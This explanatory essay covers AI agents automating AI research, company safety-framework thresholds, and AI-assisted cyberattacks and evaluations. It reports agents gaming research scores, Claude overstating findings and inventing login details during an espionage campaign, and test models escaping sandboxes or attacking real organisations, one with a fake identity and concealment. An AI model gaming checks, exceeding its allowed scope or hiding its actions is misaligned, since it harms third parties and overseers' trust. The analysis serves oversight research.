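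A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. They suspect they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

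The agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries. A person who cared about supervising stronger models would have seen that the tricks were useless for that purpose, even though they raised the score.

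In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People chose a set of public tests for each kind. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Their methods transferred better this time, and the best ones also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

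Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. The earlier failure to transfer was therefore not an inherent limit of this kind of research.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. But the researchers had no more than eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. It also points out that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. Agents that only raise existing scores would miss those failures.

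### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers call a good scientist's judgement about what to try "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test gives every participant a fixed problem, so it covers only designing experiments and interpreting results.

TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. This cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip or 120 hours have passed.

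Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Because the experts and models all used the same coding agent, a model could not outperform the experts by writing better code.

The main measure is how much computing a participant needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval for its efficiency advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small or very large.

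This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, the predicted probability that better research taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that their measure reflects taste in real AI research. They deliberately made tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and they left out choosing which problem to work on.

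Another test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), comes closer to that choice by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given their preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The researchers' preferences might be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. But the two tests suggest that models are better at choosing an experiment to raise a known score than at judging which project is worth doing.

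Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much taste if they can easily try enough ideas. This worked for weak-to-strong supervision, where the server's scores could quickly distinguish a good idea from hundreds of bad ones. It would work less well for choosing between research programmes that each take a year and have no agreed score.

### Longer tasks and tasks that are hard to score

AI systems can also complete increasingly long tasks, measured by how long people need to do them. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some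 abilities were still improving exponentially.

A model has to make many decisions to complete a task that takes a person many hours, so it is doing much more than following instructions. But a longer task doesn't necessarily give the model more choice about what to achieve. Someone at METR still wrote the task and decided what would count as success.

METR also tried tasks without a simple score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and overall they remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

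Wen and colleagues predict that the main bottleneck in alignment research will shift from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If this prediction and the agents' failure at designing tests both hold more widely, people will be left with work that agents currently do badly. But METR's staff may have a higher standard for a useful test than most researchers do, and one task isn't enough to tell how long the weakness will last.

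### How one team rated its own agents

Nine developers of ZGCM-1 individually rated their agents' autonomy on 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind. At Level 2, AI carries out procedures that people have specified. At Level 3, it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At Level 4, it plans and carries out work within objectives that people have set.

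| Kind of task | Agreed level |
|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments; deploying the model | 4 |
| Seven other kinds, including preparing data and evaluation | 3 |
| Designing the model's architecture; designing learning algorithms | 2 |

No contributor rated either kind of design above Level 3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was Level 5, at which AI also identifies research objectives. *ZGCM-1* describes one of the more autonomous cases, in which agents studied how data moved through the team's storage system and adjusted the training software to speed up training, a goal that is easy to specify and measure.

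The raters were judging their own project and had no outside standard to compare it with. They might have overrated their agents, or underrated them in the design work that researchers most value in themselves. But the levels are highest where people can state the goal in advance and quickly see whether the agent has met it, which agrees with the other evidence.

### What the safety frameworks ask for

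AI companies publish frameworks that specify which abilities would call for stronger safety measures. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

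Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of improvement in one year, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company can count expected as well as observed progress. It warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, since twice the input may produce less than twice the output.

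OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) combine similar ideas in different ways. Both companies revise these documents, so the 2025 wording may be out of date.

| Framework | What would cross the threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Models could replace the company's whole research staff | Replacement |
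| Anthropic, 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Rate |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | The effect of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Help to people |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Ability or rate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate |
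| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | AI could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Replacement |

None of these thresholds requires people to be absent. The replacement thresholds concern what a model could do, so a company could cross one while keeping all its staff. To meet them, a model would need to be able to choose some goals, because researchers choose many of their own problems and metrics. Executives could still decide the purpose of the company's research.

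The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a lower standard for replacement than the current one. It had one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatic acceleration. A system that could replace a new graduate but not her supervisor would have crossed the first threshold, but it would not meet the current policy's replacement test.

A company can also cross a rate threshold long before it can replace its staff. Suppose AI takes over 60% of a company's research work and does it six times as fast, while people do the other 40% at their old speed. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 40 days of human work and 10 days of AI work, so output doubles. If progress doubles too, the company crosses Anthropic's rate threshold while still needing people for 40% of the original work. It remains well short of the fivefold rate in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

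A model could also meet Anthropic's replacement test without changing a company's rate of progress. For example, it might be able to do all the research but cost four times as much as the staff, so a company with a fixed budget might choose not to use it.

In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR reported evidence of such acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate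 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

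Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its rate threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

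Anthropic has declared that it crossed a threshold for automated AI research without claiming that AI can replace its researchers. Someone who read only that the company had met its threshold for "automated R&D" could easily think it had made that claim.

### Whether human goal-setting becomes a bottleneck

If people must still choose the goals and metrics, they may limit how much agents can speed up research. Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a project, including 20 hours deciding what to measure and judging the results. If agents do the other 80 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents took no time, she would still need her 20 hours, so the project could never be more than five times as fast.

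In general, if a share *h* of the work stays human and agents do the rest *s* times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). The human share soon becomes more important than the speed of the agents:

| Share that stays human | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration while people set the goals, but a weak one against large acceleration, since a fivefold speed-up would compress five years of research into one. It also covers only one project at a time. The researcher could start a second project while agents work on the first, and direct five projects in 100 hours of her own time. With enough computing power, she could do this even if each agent worked no faster than she had.

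*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small trial of how much a better model helps people who stay in charge. Participants had eight hours of active time to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial was a pilot with one task, and METR chose both the task and the metric, but it shows that a better model can save people a lot of time while they remain involved.

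The estimate for Anthropic is evidence on a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, namely that extra research labour would make little difference without more computing power for experiments. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

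METR's estimate measures progress on well-defined tasks, where agents can most easily raise a score, so it is less informative about human judgement than about computing power. If agents were making models much better at benchmarks but only slightly better at work that is hard to score, the index would still rise quickly.

The human share of the work can also change as agents improve. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with those methods themselves. But more output can mean more checking, as Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed security flaws shows. If each of the researcher's projects needed 30 extra hours of checking, she could direct only two projects in 100 hours instead of five.

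She could keep up the faster pace by checking less, but she would be more likely to miss a flaw in one of her metrics. In the honesty example, someone had to read the model's answers to discover that it was saying "I'm not sure" to nearly everything. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have counted that project as a success.

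## What human-chosen targets mean for misuse and loss of control

A company that uses agents for research wants to know which jobs still need its staff, while a government is more likely to ask what harm the agents could do. A fourth view of autonomy holds that the right definition depends on which danger one has in mind. The two main dangers are misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and loss of control, in which a system does things that the people responsible for it didn't authorise and perhaps can't stop.

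By definition, a person supplies the goal in misuse. Suppose an extortionist decides to attack the hospital with the old X-ray program, a choice that takes him a minute and no technical knowledge. If an AI system can do everything else, the hospital is in just as much danger as if the system had chosen it. The risk from misuse therefore depends on how much of the attacker's skill and labour the system replaces. Replacing skill lets more people carry out attacks, and replacing labour lets each of them attack more victims.

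Loss of control depends on whether the system stays within the objective and target that people gave it. Suppose the hospital's security firm tells its system to test an isolated copy of the X-ray program, and the system then breaks into another clinic. That is a loss of control even if the clinic's defences were so poor that a mediocre system could have broken in. A highly capable system that never left the isolated copy would have stayed under control.

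The best argument for this view is that it ties the word "autonomous" to a decision somebody has to make. Police preparing for AI-assisted extortion need different facts about a system than a laboratory designing a secure test environment does. Neither needs to know who deserves credit for the system's discoveries.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

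Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It said people still chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen login details to go further, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

An operator who spent ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. In practice he would probably manage fewer, because somebody had to check Claude's results before relying on them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as login details that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. The checking happened during the operation, so it would count as human input even under the definition the company later used for Mythos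 Preview.

Cybersecurity critics, including Dan Tentler, doubted the 80–90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The figure is hard to test because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, and its report includes no logs that outsiders could count. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so the figure would miss any work that people did elsewhere. It also doesn't measure the importance of the work, since approving an attack takes minutes but may matter more than hours of scanning.

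Even if the figure is right, the campaign is better evidence that AI replaced labour than that it replaced skill. The group was well resourced, had built its own scaffold and had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind, but this campaign isn't an example of that. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated those techniques.

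### Google's report of autonomous attacks

In September 2026, Google said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, but two months later it said it had. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a framework called exploit_agent that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The framework looked for flaws that developers had just fixed, then attacked computers whose owners had not yet installed the fix, with no human in the loop.

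A person still seems to have influenced the choice of victims. Data on the server suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Under the misuse view, that human influence doesn't make the framework any less dangerous to those websites.

Google announced the findings in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a title that suggests more than the evidence shows. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) points out that the company didn't disclose how many organisations the framework had successfully attacked. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held other hacking tools, so the stolen data doesn't prove that the autonomous part worked. Some of the AI-written exploits that Google studied failed, and autonomous tools often left traces that defenders could recognise. John Hultquist,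 chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

This again suggests that AI is replacing labour, as does a case that Google reported in September. One attacker used a chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details in under six hours. ITPro reports that the attack reached a scale usually associated with larger groups. The attacker may not have needed much skill, but somebody had written the instructions the agents followed.

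Letting a system pick its own victims can also save labour. This barely helps an extortionist who wants to attack one hospital, but it saves one who wants to attack a thousand websites from having to compile a list. Who chooses the target therefore matters somewhat for misuse, because it affects the number of victims.

### A test on a simulated company network

Reports of real attacks rarely show how much help the AI had. The UK government's AI Security Institute can control that help by building simulated company networks and telling models to break into them. One of its earlier networks, The Last Ones, required 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The network was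 small and poorly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Two of the three OpenAI models tested got through it every time they completed a run:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
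|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The institute chose the network and set the objective of gaining administrative control of the network's research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only this objective. They had to find the network's weaknesses themselves, and they built some of their own tools to do it.

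The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), one criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Like the misuse view, this criterion assumes that a person supplies the goal.

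Several conditions limit what the test shows about real attacks. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so someone using the public version would not get the same results. The network had automatic defences but nobody watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users.

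A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside would. A real attacker would first have to gain that foothold, and the test doesn't show whether the models could have gained it for him. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

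For misuse, the largest gap is that the institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test covers an attacker who contributes nothing after the request. Zorz reports that a person steering the model might improve its results, so a skilled attacker could be more dangerous than the test suggests. A novice who couldn't set up the tools or gain the initial access might be less dangerous than it suggests.

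### When agents under test reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and gained access to the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to go there. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that Hugging Face was a potential source of data for completing the test. Willison (2026) says more bluntly that the model was trying to get the solutions.

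Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate depends on how the tests were set up and can't be used to predict how often a model would do this elsewhere. Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents.

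People set the task in all of Anthropic's cases. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional organisation's computer. The prompt told them they were in a simulation without internet access, which turned out to be false, and put no limits on where they could look.

| Model | Runs | How a real organisation became involved | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
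| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had the same name as the fictional one | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Harmful software that the model made public ran on 15 real systems, one of them a security company's | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't |
| An internal research model | 1 | The model couldn't reach the fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

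In the test incidents, people set the objective and assigned a target, but the models reached targets that nobody had intended. In Anthropic's search for flaws in FreeBSD, people also chose the target program, and the model stayed within it.

### Misunderstood scope or independent choice

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and found no sign that any of the models had a goal of its own. On this reading, the models followed their instructions but were wrong about where they were. If a bank's security tester attacked another company with the same name because her instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, most people would blame the instructions. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents.

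The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* likewise concluded that both companies' models seemed focused on their assigned tests. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the incidents were a cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way".

On the other reading, the models chose their own targets. ABC News described the incidents as apparent examples of AI carrying out cyberattacks "on its own initiative". A model can choose a target without having a goal of its own, because attacking someone the user never mentioned may make an assigned objective easier to achieve. An organisation that loses data this way is harmed even if the model was only trying to pass a test.

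The incidents support the two readings to different degrees. Opus 4.7 seems to have started by mistaking a real company for the one it had been given, because the names matched. Mistaken identity is a weaker explanation for what it did after it recognised that the system was real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which might be a sincere mistake or a convenient excuse.

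Mythos 5 doesn't fit either reading well. It did not choose the security company or know the company existed. It had noted in its reasoning that releasing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Its main failure was going ahead when it had reason to doubt that it was in a simulation.

The internal research model had the most freedom to choose its target, since it picked one company after scanning thousands of others. It was also the only model that stopped when it realised the target was real. A test for loss of control should therefore measure separately whether a model chooses its own target and whether it ignores a limit. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are too few to establish a trend.

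The Hugging Face case is the best evidence for independent choice. OpenAI's models had to leave the test environment to reach Hugging Face, so they can't simply have mistaken it for the assigned target. According to ABC News, this was the only incident reported by then in which a model broke out of a closed test. In the others, people had given the model internet access on purpose or by accident.

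ABC News reports that in an incident during the AI Security Institute's own testing on 28 July, Mythos 5 deceived people with a fake identity, broke into a system without permission and tried to hide what it had done. Hiding suggests that a model knows it has broken a rule, although a model that believed it was in an exercise might also hide from imaginary defenders.

Simulations can help distinguish these explanations because researchers can vary the instructions and count the attacks. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is better evidence of a tendency than a handful of accidents. In a useful follow-up, researchers would tell some models exactly which systems were in scope and leave the scope vague for others. If the clear instructions stopped nearly all of the attacks,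 misunderstood scope would be the better explanation.

### How the other definitions handle these cases

The first three views of autonomy would describe these cases using the facts in this table:

| Case | Human input during the work | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Approvals at several points | People |
| exploit_agent | None, according to Google | Apparently a person, at least by type |
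| Simulated company network | None | People |
| Anthropic's test incidents | None that would have directed the model to a real organisation | People chose a fictional target, but the models reached real ones |

Defining autonomy as no human input after the request correctly picks out the cases in which nobody was steering. But under this definition the espionage campaign ranks below the simulated network test, although the campaign harmed real organisations and the test harmed nobody. A model that stayed inside the simulated network also gets the same label as one that broke into a real company.

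Critics who say that human goals rule out full autonomy are right that people were behind the espionage. But their definition makes every case in the table "not fully autonomous", so it would mislead anyone who took that phrase to mean "safe". OpenAI's models had an assigned goal, but it did not keep them on an assigned target. Luck and d'Inverno's theory of agents helps explain why. In their example, a factory robot derives the goal of recharging from a broader motivation. OpenAI's models similarly appear to have derived the goal of reaching Hugging Face from the objective of completing a test.

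The incidents also show that a veto may offer little protection. Anthropic's staff could have stopped any of the runs, but the company did not find the earliest incidents, from April, until July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either.

A stage-by-stage description handles the cases best, but only if it records both the target people assigned and the target the system reached. The entry "Target: chosen by people" would have been accurate before Anthropic's tests began but misleading afterwards. The risk-based view is still needed to show which stage matters for which danger.

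The risk-based view has its own weaknesses. Measuring how much skill a system replaces requires comparing attackers who have the system with attackers who don't, and neither Anthropic's account of the espionage nor the institute's test does this. The view also gives "autonomous" two meanings, so a reader can't tell whether a "highly autonomous" model makes crime easier or ignores its instructions. A writer who uses the word this way has to name the danger each time.

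### Legal responsibility

In the espionage campaign, the AI's share of the work makes little difference to who is to blame, because the operators chose the victims and approved the attacks.

The test incidents are harder because nobody seems to have wanted the break-ins. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says lawsuits are possible. But some legal experts expect criminal cases in the United States to face an extremely high burden, because the attacks were autonomous and there is no evidence that the companies designed the models to hack other networks. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models intending to commit a crime. That approach could cover someone who built a framework like exploit_agent, but probably not a company whose test went wrong.

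Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, focuses on precautions instead of intent. He compares the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't tell the tiger to hurt anyone but knew it could. On this approach, the questions are what the companies knew about their models, how well they understood what might happen and what safeguards they had.

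Calling a system autonomous can therefore help or hurt its developer, depending on the case. If the model chose the victim itself, prosecutors will find it harder to show that anyone at the company intended that particular break-in. But a company that advertises how much its models can do without supervision will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to supervise them. The July disclosures probably make that argument even harder for any company that has a similar accident later. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical", though they did not establish an industry pattern.
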